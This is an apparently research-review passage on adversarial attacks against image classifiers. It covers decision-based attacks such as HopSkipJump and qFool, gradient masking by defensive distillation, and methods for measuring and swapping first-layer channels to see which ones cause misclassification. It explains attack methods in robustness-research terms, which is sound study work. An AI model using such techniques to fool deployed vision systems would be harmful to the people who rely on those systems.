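HopSkipJump uses 100√*t* probes in iteration *t*, which is 100 in the first and 707 in the fiftieth. Even with 707 probes, most of the gradient estimate is noise. One estimate would need about 20,600 probes to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the true gradient. That is nearly as many as the first fifty iterations use in total (about 23,900).

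An estimate with a cosine of 0.14 with the gradient is still useful. A single random direction typically has a cosine between 0.01 and 0.02, so 100 labels make the direction about ten times better aligned. An attack that repeats the estimate many times can make steady progress even if each direction is poorly aligned.

### From noisy steps to a finished perturbation

Not all of the noise from a step remains in the final perturbation. When the binary search pulls the image towards the original, it shrinks the whole perturbation, including sideways components left over from earlier steps. Later steps add new noise, but they are shorter. How much noise remains depends on how long the attack runs.

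Stopping a decision-based attack early can change how much each input contributes, as the four-input linear classifier from the previous section shows. Its margin is 0.6 + 3*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + *δ*₃ + *δ*₄, and its shortest ℓ2 perturbation to the boundary is −(0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The perturbation −(0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) also reaches the boundary but is twice as long. A decision-based attack could pass through this point on its way to the shortest perturbation. If it stopped there, the first input would contribute nothing to the fall in the margin, compared with 75% at the shortest perturbation.

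The difference between the two perturbations runs parallel to the boundary, so it does not affect the margin. It makes up three-quarters of the longer perturbation's squared length. In general, if the boundary is flat and a perturbation is *k* times as long as the shortest one, the parallel part makes up 1 − 1/*k*² of the perturbation's squared length.

If HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 norm of 0.13 on CIFAR-10 after 20,000 queries is close to the minimum, sideways components would make up about 95% of the perturbation's squared length after 1,000 queries and 62% after 5,000. These figures indicate only the scale of the effect, because they apply a flat-boundary formula to medians over many images.

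Random noise of this kind affects every first-layer channel whose kernel weights are not all zero. If each input value changes by independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the pre-activation output of a kernel with weights *w* changes by noise with standard deviation *σ*‖*w*‖₂ at every position. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input of a network like Coppola and Lee's is a sum of the first layer's kernel patterns, each weighted by how strongly the loss depends on its channel at that position. A perturbation that follows the gradient is therefore weighted towards patterns that matter to the output, while random noise is not.

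Noise can lower the margin through one channel and raise it by the same amount through another, leaving the margin unchanged overall. An experimenter who measured these channels separately would find two effects, although together they did nothing to cause the error.

The difference between decision-based and gradient-based attacks should fade as the number of queries grows. At a stationary point, the decision-based attack's ℓ2 perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, as is the solution of the Carlini-Wagner problem with *κ* = 0. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 a targeted HopSkipJump attack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match Carlini-Wagner's average ℓ2 norm of 0.33. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, the targeted attack did not catch up within 25,000 queries.

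Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing each estimated gradient in PopSkipJump, their version of HopSkipJump for noisy classifiers, with the true one. The two versions produced perturbations of about the same size, which was also comparable to that of two established gradient-based attacks. They tested only 100 images of handwritten digits and 50 from CIFAR-10, and they compared perturbation sizes without examining channels. An attack can have several solutions of similar size, so the two versions may have worked through different channels.

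A decision-based attack's lack of access to gradients is a reason to expect a more widespread effect across channels mainly when the run stops early. The success rate doesn't show how far a run has progressed, because HopSkipJump's image is misclassified from the start. The total number of queries and the median perturbation size are more informative. How the attack divides its queries seems to matter less. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used up to five times as many probes per iteration, HopSkipJump reached about the same perturbation size for the same total number of queries.

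### Attacks that change the perturbation's shape

Researchers have since developed many decision-based attacks. The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) covers seven from 2019 to early 2021 alone. Most of the work aims to reduce the number of queries, but some methods also change what the perturbation looks like.

An attack can save queries by searching fewer dimensions. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced qFool, which estimates the gradient from labels much as HopSkipJump does. Its untargeted version then returns to the original image and searches along the estimated direction until the label changes. The final perturbation is a multiple of the last estimate, so it keeps all of that estimate's noise.

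For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the flat-boundary formula gives a cosine of 0.20 with 10,000 probes. At that cosine, the perturbation would be five times as long as the shortest one, and its mean squared change would be 25 times as large. In a test on 50 images with about 10,000 queries each, qFool's mean squared change was 42 times DeepFool's on VGG-19 and about 600 times DeepFool's on ResNet-50. Noise in the estimate could explain much of the gap on VGG-19 but little of the gap on ResNet-50, which suggests that ResNet-50's boundary was far from flat or that the search had other difficulties.

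Liu and colleagues reduced the noise by restricting the probes to low spatial frequencies. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, and kept only the 75 by 75 lowest-frequency waves. This cut the mean squared change by 27% to 60% on the three networks tested. The resulting perturbations vary more smoothly across the image than random noise.

Smoothness could affect which channels respond. A very slow wave, like a uniform brightening, would barely affect a kernel whose weights sum to zero in each colour, but it would affect kernels with nonzero sums much more. This difference is probably smaller for the faster waves that qFool keeps, because the fastest repeats about every six pixels and so still varies noticeably across a three-pixel kernel.

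The gain might come from low frequencies themselves or just from having fewer dimensions to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by restricting a gradient-based attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always worked best of the four, but they beat an unrestricted attack by a wide margin only on defended models. In one test, they made perturbations on three ordinary networks and applied them to others. Restricting the attack to low frequencies raised the success rate from 18% to 46% against an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images) but lowered it from 70% to 65% against an ordinary one.

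These results are compatible with qFool's gains on ordinary networks. An attack that computes exact gradients has no estimation noise to reduce, so restricting it to low frequencies only removes options. Restricting an attack that relies on labels removes the same options but makes its gradient estimate more accurate. Sharma and colleagues also found that the advantage of low frequencies did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and have a much narrower range of frequencies. qFool's results on large images may therefore be weak evidence about small networks like Coppola and Lee's.

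Other attacks use a second model to shape the perturbation. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes a method that searches a space spanned by random vectors and "priors", which are directions obtained from substitute models. The method estimates the part of the true gradient that lies in this space. If the priors are good, the perturbation contains less random noise, but it may also reflect features of the substitute models. Differences between its channel effects and HopSkipJump's could therefore come from the outside information each attack uses as well as from the algorithms.

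*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* needs no substitute model and focuses on estimating the gradient's sign efficiently. Like the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump, the attack uses the sign to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value and ignores how much each pixel matters.

### When gradients are masked

Decision-based attacks have an advantage over gradient-based ones when a model's gradients are misleading. This can happen through gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary far enough to make the model robust. The standard example is defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities.

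Defensive distillation makes the logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Brendel and colleagues write that it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It should not stop a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted labels, because these do not depend on the scale of the logits.

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks to confirm this. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks, while the Boundary Attack succeeded. With distillation, its median squared perturbation rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on handwritten digits and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. They describe the sizes as fairly similar, which is more accurate for the digits than for CIFAR-10, where the perturbation's ℓ2 norm grew by about 50%. That norm was still about 0.2, far too small for the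 network to count as robust.

HopSkipJump gave similar results on a distilled digit classifier. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 86% after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Against an adversarially trained classifier, it reached only 11% after 50,000 queries, and a multi-step gradient attack reached 7.4%. Adversarial training made errors within the limit harder to find with or without gradients, whereas distillation mainly hid them from attackers who used gradients.

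Randomness in the output labels is a greater obstacle, because one wrong label can send HopSkipJump's binary search to the wrong part of the line. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's output labels, the median length of HopSkipJump's perturbations more than tripled. PopSkipJump, which estimates the noise and adjusts its number of queries, was almost unaffected. HopSkipJump could therefore produce long, noisy perturbations on a network that keeps a random component active during inference, even with a large query budget.

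A decision-based attack can be used to check whether a gradient-based one worked. If HopSkipJump finds much shorter perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on the same images and in the same norm, the gradient-based search has probably failed, and the channels it affects may reflect that failure more than any general property of gradient-based attacks.

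## Measuring how much each channel changes

Once every image has an adversarial version, the simplest test for concentration is to run both versions through the network and compare their channel values. This takes two forward passes per pair and doesn't modify the network. It can show which channels change in value or become active, but not which ones cause the error.

### Recording a layer

The procedure has four steps:

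1. Choose images that the network labels correctly, and make an adversarial version of each.
2. Run both versions through the network and save the output of the same layer.
3. Average each channel over all its positions.
4. Subtract the clean average from the attacked one, and summarise the differences over all the images.

For a channel with *R* rows and *C* columns, the average in step 3 is

*h*ⱼ = (1/*RC*) Σ *f*ⱼ(*r*, *c*),

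where *f*ⱼ(*r*, *c*) is the channel's value at one position. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, used this average to compare clean and attacked images.

The average loses more information in some layers than in others. In ResNet-18's second-to-last layer, it loses nothing that could affect the label, because the network averages each channel there before computing the logits. In an early layer, changes in opposite directions can cancel. If a channel changes by +1, −1, +1 and −1 at four positions, its average stays the same, although the next layer receives a different grid. Zhang and colleagues' neuron sensitivity avoids this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each change before averaging.

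Averaging also dilutes local changes. For example, a change of 2 at 10 of 100 positions moves the average by only 0.2. According to *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023), adversarial examples change only some of the values within an activation, so this dilution probably matters in practice.

The comparison also needs a control, because harmless noise changes channels too. One option is to shuffle the perturbation's values among the pixels. Before any clipping to the valid pixel range, the shuffled version has the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms as the original but almost none of its alignment with the gradient. If a first-layer channel changes just as much under the shuffled perturbation, the change may simply be due to large weights in its kernel.

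### Magnitude, frequency and the effective number of channels

The change in magnitude is the average of *h*ⱼ′ − *h*ⱼ over image pairs, where the prime marks the attacked version. Activation frequency is the share of images on which a channel is active. Bai and colleagues usually counted a channel as active if its activation exceeded 1% of the highest value, the same threshold Yan and colleagues used.

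These two measures can give different results. An attack that doubled every channel would double the magnitudes but leave the frequencies unchanged, because the threshold would also double. An attack that raised one inactive channel to just above the threshold on every image would increase its frequency from 0% to 100% but hardly change its magnitude.

Neither measure gives a single number for how many channels share the change. The participation ratio does. If *a*ⱼ is the absolute size of the change in channel *j*, the ratio is

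*P* = (Σ *a*ⱼ)² / Σ *a*ⱼ².

When *n* channels change equally and the rest don't change, *P* equals *n*. Suppose that in a layer of 16 channels, three account for 15%, 12% and 10% of the total change, and the other 13 share the remaining 63% equally (about 4.85% each). The squares of these shares add up to 0.0225 + 0.0144 + 0.0100 + 0.0305 = 0.0774, so *P* = 1/0.0774, or about 12.9. The top three channels have about twice the share they would have in an even split, but the change is still widespread. If three channels had 30% each and the other 13 shared the last 10% equally, *P* would be about 3.7.

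The ratio depends on choices that a study should report. Some researchers square the changes before computing *P*, which lowers *P* from 12.9 to 6.8 in the first example.

*P* also depends on the scale of each channel. In a ReLU network, multiplying a channel by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. If all 16 channels had changed equally, rescaling one channel this way would reduce *P* from 16 to 5.4. Dividing each channel's change by that channel's standard deviation on clean images removes this dependence.

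The order of averaging can make an even larger difference. If an attack changes only one channel per image, but a different one each time, every image has a *P* of 1. Averaging the changes over many images before computing *P* could give a value of 16. An experimenter who wants to know how an attack works on individual images should compute *P* for each image and then average.

Finally, *P* counts channels without identifying them. In the three-channel cat-and-dog example from the first section, *P* is about 1.26 for both the changes in value and the effects on the margin, even though channel A dominates the changes and channel C dominates the effects.

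### More even activity near the output

Bai and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, both normally and adversarially. They recorded the activations of the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer on clean test images and on versions attacked with 20-step PGD.

In the normally trained networks, attacked images generally produced higher activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the activations on attacked images. VGG16 had many more channels at zero than ResNet-18.

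For each class, the researchers ranked the channels by how often clean images activated them. Attacked images often activated the lowest-ranked channels and suppressed some of the highest-ranked ones, so their activations were spread more evenly across the channels. Adversarial training brought the activation frequencies for clean and attacked images closer together, but attacked images still activated many of the channels ranked from about 350th to 500th. The training therefore corrected the high activation magnitudes better than it corrected the even spread.

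The pattern recurred on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on ImageNet. For ImageNet, Bai and colleagues used 5,900 dog photographs and a ResNet-152 attacked with 30-step PGD. They also tried thresholds of 0.5% and 5% on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and found the same general pattern, though their plots for this check omit the normally trained network.

Activation frequencies can become more even across a set of images without any single image activating more channels. Suppose clean images of one class always activate the same 50 channels, and an untargeted attack sends these images in equal numbers to five wrong classes, each with 50 channels of its own. Each attacked image would still activate 50 channels, but the set would activate 250 channels, each in 20% of the images, so the frequency plot would look much flatter.

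The ImageNet result is harder to explain this way, because the clean dog photographs already come from more than a hundred classes. Computing a participation ratio for each image would settle the question, as would a comparison with clean images from the classes the classifier assigns to the attacked ones.

Ranking channels by clean frequency also exaggerates the flattening. Channels at the top have little room to rise and those at the bottom have little room to fall, so almost any change in the pattern of activity will make it look more even.

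### Channels for and against the correct class

Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking channels on their final-layer weights, which do not depend on the test images. They call a channel positively relevant to a class if increasing its activation raises that class's logit, and negatively relevant if it lowers the logit or leaves it unchanged. PGD tended to amplify the negatively relevant channels of a normally trained ResNet-18, as the first section described.

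Adversarial training reduced this effect but did not remove it. In the adversarially trained network, attacked images still activated around 150 channels between the 350th and 512th places much more strongly than clean images did.

Under PGD with 20 steps, the adversarially trained network labelled 69.0% of attacked automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cats. The most active channels for automobiles usually had the largest weights, while those for cats ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. This weaker match between activity and weight might help explain why cats were easier to attack, but comparing two classes can't show that it was the cause.

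Some over-activation of opposing channels follows from the arithmetic of the last layer. For a fixed wrong class *k*, the margin over that class changes by

Δ*m* = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵧ − *w*ⱼₖ) Δ*h*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼᵧ is the channel's weight for the true class *y*. An attack can make this sum negative by lowering channels that favour the true class or by raising channels that favour the wrong one. After a ReLU, a channel can't fall below zero, so lowering it can only do limited damage. Raising one has no such limit. An attack like PGD, which usually continues past the boundary, would therefore be expected to raise opposing channels even if it began by lowering supporting ones.

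The same formula shows a limit of ranking channels by the true class's weights alone. A channel with a weight of −0.2 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog" is negatively relevant to "cat", but raising its activation by 1 increases the margin of "cat" over "dog" by 0.3. To measure damage in the last layer, an experimenter should multiply each channel's change by the difference between its weights for the two classes, and can then compute *P* from those products.

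Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, studied which concepts the changed channels respond to. For each channel of a ResNet-152, they marked the parts of an image where its value was in the top 5% for that channel over the whole dataset. Their sensitivity score is the average distance between the marked areas before and after an attack:

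*v*ⱼ = average of ‖*M*ⱼ(*x*) − *M*ⱼ(*x′*)‖₂,

where *M*ⱼ is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside. Unlike a channel average, this score rises if the active area moves across the image without changing in size. But it doesn't register how far a value lies above or below the cutoff.

Using untargeted PGD, Xu and colleagues found that the most sensitive channels were usually better detectors of recognisable concepts than randomly chosen channels. This link was stronger in deep layers. In one targeted example, an attack that changed the classifier's label from table lamp to studio couch weakened the responses of lamp detectors near the output and strengthened those of sofa detectors. Another targeted attack, from airliner to seashore, weakened airplane detectors and strengthened beach detectors.

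These examples suggest that an attack partly replaces the evidence for one class with evidence for another. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' frequency plots. When channels are ranked by their activity on clean images, moving activity from one set of channels to another also lowers the values at the top of the ranking and raises those at the bottom.

Xu and colleagues also removed the perturbation from one 13-by-13-pixel region at a time and recorded the logits. They labelled a region as promoting if its perturbation raised the target class's logit more than twice as much as it lowered the true class's logit, and as suppressing in the opposite case. In an attack that changed the classification from badger to computer, most regions promoted the target. This test shows the causal effect of image regions, but not which channels carried that effect.

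### Growth from layer to layer

A perturbation too small to see at the input can be large near the output. One way to track its growth is the relative change at layer *l*,

*E*ₗ = ‖*f*ₗ(*x′*) − *f*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*ₗ(*x*)‖,

where *f*ₗ is the layer's full output. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, plotted this quantity for 30 images in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The attack's effect grew through the layers and finished far above that of Gaussian noise.

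They also tried to remove the perturbation with a denoising network. For attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel difference from the original image by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. Accuracy still fell from 14.4% to 13.8%, because the remaining perturbation grew to nearly its previous size by the top layer.

Linear algebra gives an upper limit on this growth. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states it for a ReLU network:

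‖*δ*ₗ‖₂ ≤ *σ*ₗ ‖*δ*ₗ₋₁‖₂,

where *δ*ₗ is the change at layer *l* and *σ*ₗ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The paper concludes that a layer amplifies the change when *σ*ₗ is above 1, but the inequality only permits this. A layer that multiplies one input by 3 and another by 0.5 has a *σ*ₗ of 3, yet it halves a change in the second input. Growth depends on whether the perturbation lies in a direction that the layer stretches.

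An attack grows more than random noise of equal size because it points more directly against the margin's gradient. To a first approximation, a perturbation changes the margin by the product of its length, the length of the margin's gradient and the cosine of the angle between them. A perturbation directly against the gradient has a cosine of −1. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.018, positive or negative, so it would have to be about 55 times as long to change the margin as much.

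In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much the change in a layer's values grew from one layer to the next, using four convolutional networks on each of three datasets. They divided the squared change at each layer by the number of values in the layer, then compared the result with that of the layer before. They also measured this growth under random crops, horizontal flips and random noise, and used the mean plus three standard deviations of those measurements as the bound for each step between layers.

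Averaged over the 12 combinations, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at some step, compared with 3.6% of the harmless changes. The largest step contributed 70% of the attacked images' total growth, which Yun and colleagues computed by adding up the growth ratios of all the steps. The results for two of the networks show how the location varied:

| Dataset | Network | Attacked images above the bound | Largest step's share of growth | Most frequent largest step |
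|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 89.9% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 96.8% | 62.7% | Final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 59.8% | Third to fourth block |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 83.9% | 77.6% | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 75.7% | Third to fourth block |
| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 81.6% | 78.4% | Input to first block |

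The measure itself may explain part of this variation, because it divides the total squared change by the number of values. ResNet-18 has 512 final features but only 10 logits on CIFAR-10, so the same total change would look about 51 times larger at the logits. The factor is about 5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about a half on ImageNet, which has 1,000. All four networks had their largest step at the logits on CIFAR-10, and none did on the other two datasets.

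The comparison with harmless changes is also uneven. Flipping an image alters most of its pixels considerably, which leaves the two versions little room to diverge further. Noise matched to the attack's size would be a fairer reference than a pool that includes crops and flips.

Relative measures show growth in different layers. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) tracked the relative ℓ2 distance across layers for 1,000 images under the Carlini-Wagner attack. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the distance grew slowly in the first and last layers and faster in some of the middle ones. These results don't directly conflict with the table, which covers different networks and a different attack, but together they don't identify one layer where perturbations generally grow. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also cautions that feature noise is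 difficult to compare between models with different architectures or training.

The amount of change also depends on the attack, even among gradient-based attacks. In *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022), PGD produced a much higher relative change than the one-step sign method in every experiment. Yun and colleagues found that nearly all PGD examples exceeded their bound at some step, compared with 94% for the sign method, 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for Carlini-Wagner.

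The total change can grow in a few layers without being concentrated in a few channels. For example, a step between layers could multiply it by 50 and spread it evenly over 512 channels.

### Vision transformers and attacks without gradients

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, which its layers update. It has no convolutional channels, and the nearest equivalent is one position in that list, or one neuron in the small networks that process each token. An extra token, CLS, collects information for the final decision.

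In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), Islam, Chacko and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images on ViT-B, a 12-layer model, and compared the clean and attacked CLS tokens by cosine similarity. The tokens remained similar in layers 0 to 2, gradually diverged in layers 3 to 8 and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11. The attack uses gradients to adjust an image until its final representation matches that of a target image, so the attack's design partly explains the large difference in the last layers.

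Islam and colleagues also scored each neuron by its activation times its gradient, a rough estimate of its influence, and took the top 2% for each image. The share of these neurons that were important only on the attacked image rose to 60–70% in the late layers before falling in the last one. They describe this as adversarial effects spreading. But the group's size is fixed at 2%, so the share measures how many of its members changed. In a layer of 768 neurons, the group has about 15, and 9 or 10 of them would be new. The attack could replace most of the important neurons without acting through more of them.

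More recent work on transformers doesn't fill this gap. Despite its title, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) studies common image corruptions such as blur, which aren't optimised to fool the model.

The main channel studies measured channels only under gradient-based attacks. Bai et al., Yan et al. and Xu et al. each used PGD, so their results come from attacks with both a fixed budget and full access to gradients. Coppola and Lee included a decision-based attack, HopSkipJump, but they swapped channels instead of measuring how much each one changed.

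The closest evidence comes from Square Attack, which uses the classifier's output scores but not its gradients. Yun and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct a ResNet-110's intermediate layers from its last one, then scored images by how large and uneven the reconstruction errors were. With both attacks limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, an AutoAttack example scored higher than a clean image 99.99% of the time, but a Square Attack example did so only 85% of the time. Square Attack may therefore disturb the layers less distinctively, though the score covers whole layers and does not show how many channels changed.

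The shuffled control would be especially important for HopSkipJump, because a run that stops early leaves noise that could raise the participation ratio without contributing to the error.

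## Swapping channels to find which ones cause the error

To find which channel changes cause the error, an experimenter has to alter some channels and leave the rest unchanged. Coppola and Lee do this with a channel swap they call Adversarial Intervention.

### One swap, step by step

Coppola and Lee cut the network in two just after the layer they want to study. The first part, *g*_A, turns an image into that layer's channels, and the second part, *g*_B, turns the channels into logits. A swap then takes four steps:

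1. Run the clean image *x* through *g*_A to get the clean channels *h*, and run those through *g*_B to get the clean logits.
2. Attack the image, and run the result *x′* through *g*_A to get the attacked channels *h′*.
3. Choose a set of channels, Φ, and replace those channels of *h* with the same channels of *h′*.
4. Run the mixture, *h*(Φ), through *g*_B and compare the new logits and label with the clean ones.

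A mask carries out the third step. Let *m*ⱼ be 0 if channel *j* is in Φ and 1 if it isn't. Then

*h*(Φ) = *m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · *h′*,

where each *m*ⱼ multiplies the whole grid of its channel. If Φ is empty, the mixture is the clean layer. If Φ contains every channel, the mixture is the attacked layer, so the swap must reproduce the attack's own success rate. That gives a simple check on the code.

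### Scores for sets and for single channels

The swap has two scores. The average effect on logits, AEL, is the average Euclidean distance between the logits before and after the swap:

AEL(Φ) = average of ‖*g*_B(*h*) − *g*_B(*h*(Φ))‖₂.

The average effect on accuracy, AEA, is the share of images that the network gets wrong after the swap:

AEA(Φ) = 1 − (share of images still labelled correctly).

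Coppola and Lee use only images that the network did not see in training and labels correctly, so accuracy before any swap is 100%.

AEL can be high even if no label changes, because it also counts changes that leave the margin unaffected. AEA avoids this problem, but it counts any wrong label, including one that the full attack would not have produced.

A layer with *n* channels has *n*! / (*s*!(*n* − *s*)!) sets of *s* channels. That makes 560 sets of 3 in a layer of 16, and 35,960 sets of 4 in a layer of 32. A 16-channel layer has 65,535 non-empty sets in total, few enough to test them all, but a 32-channel layer has over four billion.

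To score one channel, Coppola and Lee average over all the sets of a given size that include it:

AELⱼ(*s*) = average of AEL(Φ) over all Φ of size *s* that contain *j*.

AEAⱼ(*s*) works the same way. With sets of 3 from 16 channels, each channel's score averages 105 sets.

These averages also include the effects of a channel's companions. Suppose three of the 16 channels each have an effect of 5, the other 13 have none, and effects simply add up. With sets of 3, an influential channel scores 6.33, but a channel with no effect still scores 2. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, use a formula from game theory that removes the companions' share by measuring what each channel adds to a set:

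φⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|).

The sum runs over every set *S* without channel *j*, *V* is the score the experimenter chose, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With AEL as the score, the formula would give 5 and 0 in the example. Large networks require sampling to estimate its value, but in a 16-channel layer the experimenter can compute it exactly from the full set of swap results.

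### Three first layers under Auto-PGD

Coppola and Lee ran the swap on the first convolutional layer of three networks trained without any defence. The datasets included a two-digit version of MNIST, with only handwritten 3s and 7s, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of all three networks to 0%.

| | Two-digit MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
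| Network | Four convolutional layers | ResNet-20 | EfficientNetV2 |
| Channels in the first layer | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Clean test accuracy | 98.92% | 92.27% | 96.07% |
| ℓ∞ limit of the attack | 0.30 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Set sizes tested | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 4 |
| Accuracy lost to some of the worst sets | Over 70% (7 channels) | Over 90% (3 channels) | Over 50% (4 channels) |

CIFAR-10 gave the clearest result. Swapping one channel reduced accuracy by at most 19%, while swapping the worst sets of three reduced it by over 90%. Coppola and Lee report a 98% reduction in the most extreme case. Most of the 560 sets of three had little effect. Most sets of seven had large effects, though a few had almost none.

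The worst sets of three fooled the network on more images than their channels did separately. Each channel alone fooled it on at most 19% of images, so the three single swaps can account for at most 57%. At least a third of the images therefore kept their labels under each single swap but lost them when all three channels were swapped together. This can happen without any special interaction between channels, because their effects can simply add up. If an image has a margin of 4 and each channel lowers it by 1.5, no single channel changes the label, but all three together bring the margin to −0.5.

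Each score uses the same set of channels for every image. An AEA above 90% therefore means that the same three channels are enough for nearly all the images, which an average of channel changes could not show. A low AEA does not mean that an attack needs more than three channels per image, because no fixed set would score high if the attack worked through a different three channels on each image.

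The MNIST network was much harder to break by swapping only a few channels. Coppola and Lee suggest this is because its task is simple and its features are redundant. In EfficientNetV2, swapping four channels, an eighth of the first layer, was enough to reduce accuracy by more than half, although they had expected more redundancy there because the layer has twice as many channels. The three networks differ in architecture, task and attack budget, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one of these.

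### How stable the ranking is

On CIFAR-10, the channels with the largest effects in sets of three also had the largest effects alone. On all three networks, the ranking by AEL stayed fairly stable as the sets grew.

Some of this stability comes from the averaging. If effects add up, then for sets of *s* channels in a layer of *n*, the gap between two channels' scores is (*n* − *s*)/(*n* − 1) times the gap between their separate effects. In a 16-channel layer, the gap shrinks to 87% of its full size for sets of 3, 60% for sets of 7 and 7% for sets of 15, but the order of the channels stays the same. A stable ranking is therefore evidence that the effects roughly add up, but rankings at different set sizes don't independently confirm one another. The shrinking gap may also help explain why Coppola and Lee found channels harder to tell apart in larger sets, which they attribute to interactions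 between channels.

To test whether two channels differ, they used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. They compared the AELs of sets containing channel *j* but not *k* with those of sets containing *k* but not *j*. With sets of 3 from 16 channels, each group has 91 members. The highest-ranked channels differed significantly from the lowest-ranked ones (*p* < 0.05).

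The test treats the sets as independent observations, but they share channels and all come from the same trained network. A low *p*-value is evidence that the channels of this network differ, but it does not show whether a second ResNet-20, trained from a different random start, would be equally vulnerable through three channels. Training several copies and repeating the swaps would test that.

### Why kernels with large weights rank high

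Coppola and Lee found that channels with larger effects tended to have kernels with a larger ℓ2 norm. They attribute this to large weights amplifying the perturbation. In a first layer, the effect of the weights can be calculated exactly.

A convolution is linear apart from its constant. Writing *w*ⱼ for the kernel, *b*ⱼ for the constant and ∗ for convolution, the layer's raw output is *h*ⱼ(*x*) = *w*ⱼ ∗ *x* + *b*ⱼ, so

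*h*ⱼ(*x* + *δ*) − *h*ⱼ(*x*) = (*w*ⱼ ∗ *x* + *w*ⱼ ∗ *δ* + *b*ⱼ) − (*w*ⱼ ∗ *x* + *b*ⱼ) = *w*ⱼ ∗ *δ*.

The image drops out, and the change in the channel is the kernel convolved with the perturbation. At one position, this is the dot product of the kernel with *q*, the 27 perturbation values underneath it. The average squared change over all positions is then

average of (*w*ⱼ · *q*)² = ‖*w*ⱼ‖² × average of (*u*ⱼ · *q*)²,

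where *u*ⱼ is the kernel rescaled to length 1.

Only the second factor depends on the attack. Independent random noise has the same average strength in every direction, so the channels would rank exactly by norm. An optimised perturbation is stronger along some patterns than others and can reorder kernels of similar norm. But a kernel with a norm of 1 can rank above one with a norm of 3 only if the perturbation's mean squared strength is more than nine times as large along the smaller kernel's pattern. Large differences in norm therefore tend to remain when the attack changes.

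The rest of the network also tends to make channel rankings similar across attacks. For small changes, how strongly the logits respond to a given channel depends on the network and the clean image, not on which attack produced the change. As this would lead us to expect, Coppola and Lee found much the same ranking of channel sets by AEL under Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump.

But the norm itself is probably not the cause. The standard ResNet-20 design follows its first convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's typical mean and divides by its typical standard deviation. As *Norm matters* (2018) explains, this makes the kernel's norm irrelevant to the layers that follow. Multiplying a kernel by 10 also multiplies the channel's standard deviation by 10, so the division cancels the change, and the network's outputs and every AEL stay the same.

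After normalisation, the change in the channel is

*a*ⱼ (*w*ⱼ ∗ *δ*) / *s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the channel's standard deviation on ordinary images and *a*ⱼ is a scale learned during training. What counts is how strongly the kernel responds to the perturbation compared with ordinary images. A kernel that subtracts neighbouring pixels responds weakly to the smooth parts of a photograph, so its *s*ⱼ is small and the division amplifies any perturbation it picks up. A better predictor than the raw norm would be *a*ⱼ‖*w*ⱼ‖/*s*ⱼ. The swap itself gives the same result before or after normalisation and the ReLU, because both treat each channel separately.

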